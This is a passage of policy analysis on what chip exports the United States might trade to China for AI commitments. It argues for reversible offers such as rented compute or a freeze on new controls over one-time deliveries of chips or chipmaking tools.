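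Chips in monitored sites are a borderline case. A modest delivery to these sites could be justified if China would need longer to rewire them than the United States would need to respond, but that seems doubtful with current methods.

Washington should not trade a large up-front delivery of chips for statements, incident channels, limits on releases or open-ended training caps, because the value of these commitments depends mostly on what China does afterwards. It should instead offer rented compute or a freeze on new controls, and continue either one only while China complies. A training cap could be worth more than everything else on the list, but only while it is in force.

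No commitment China might realistically make would justify giving it advanced chipmaking tools or teaching its engineers to use them, because the effects would outlast any registry or pause. Dismantling chip factories would be a comparable sacrifice, but a country that wants chipmaking tools is very unlikely to offer that.
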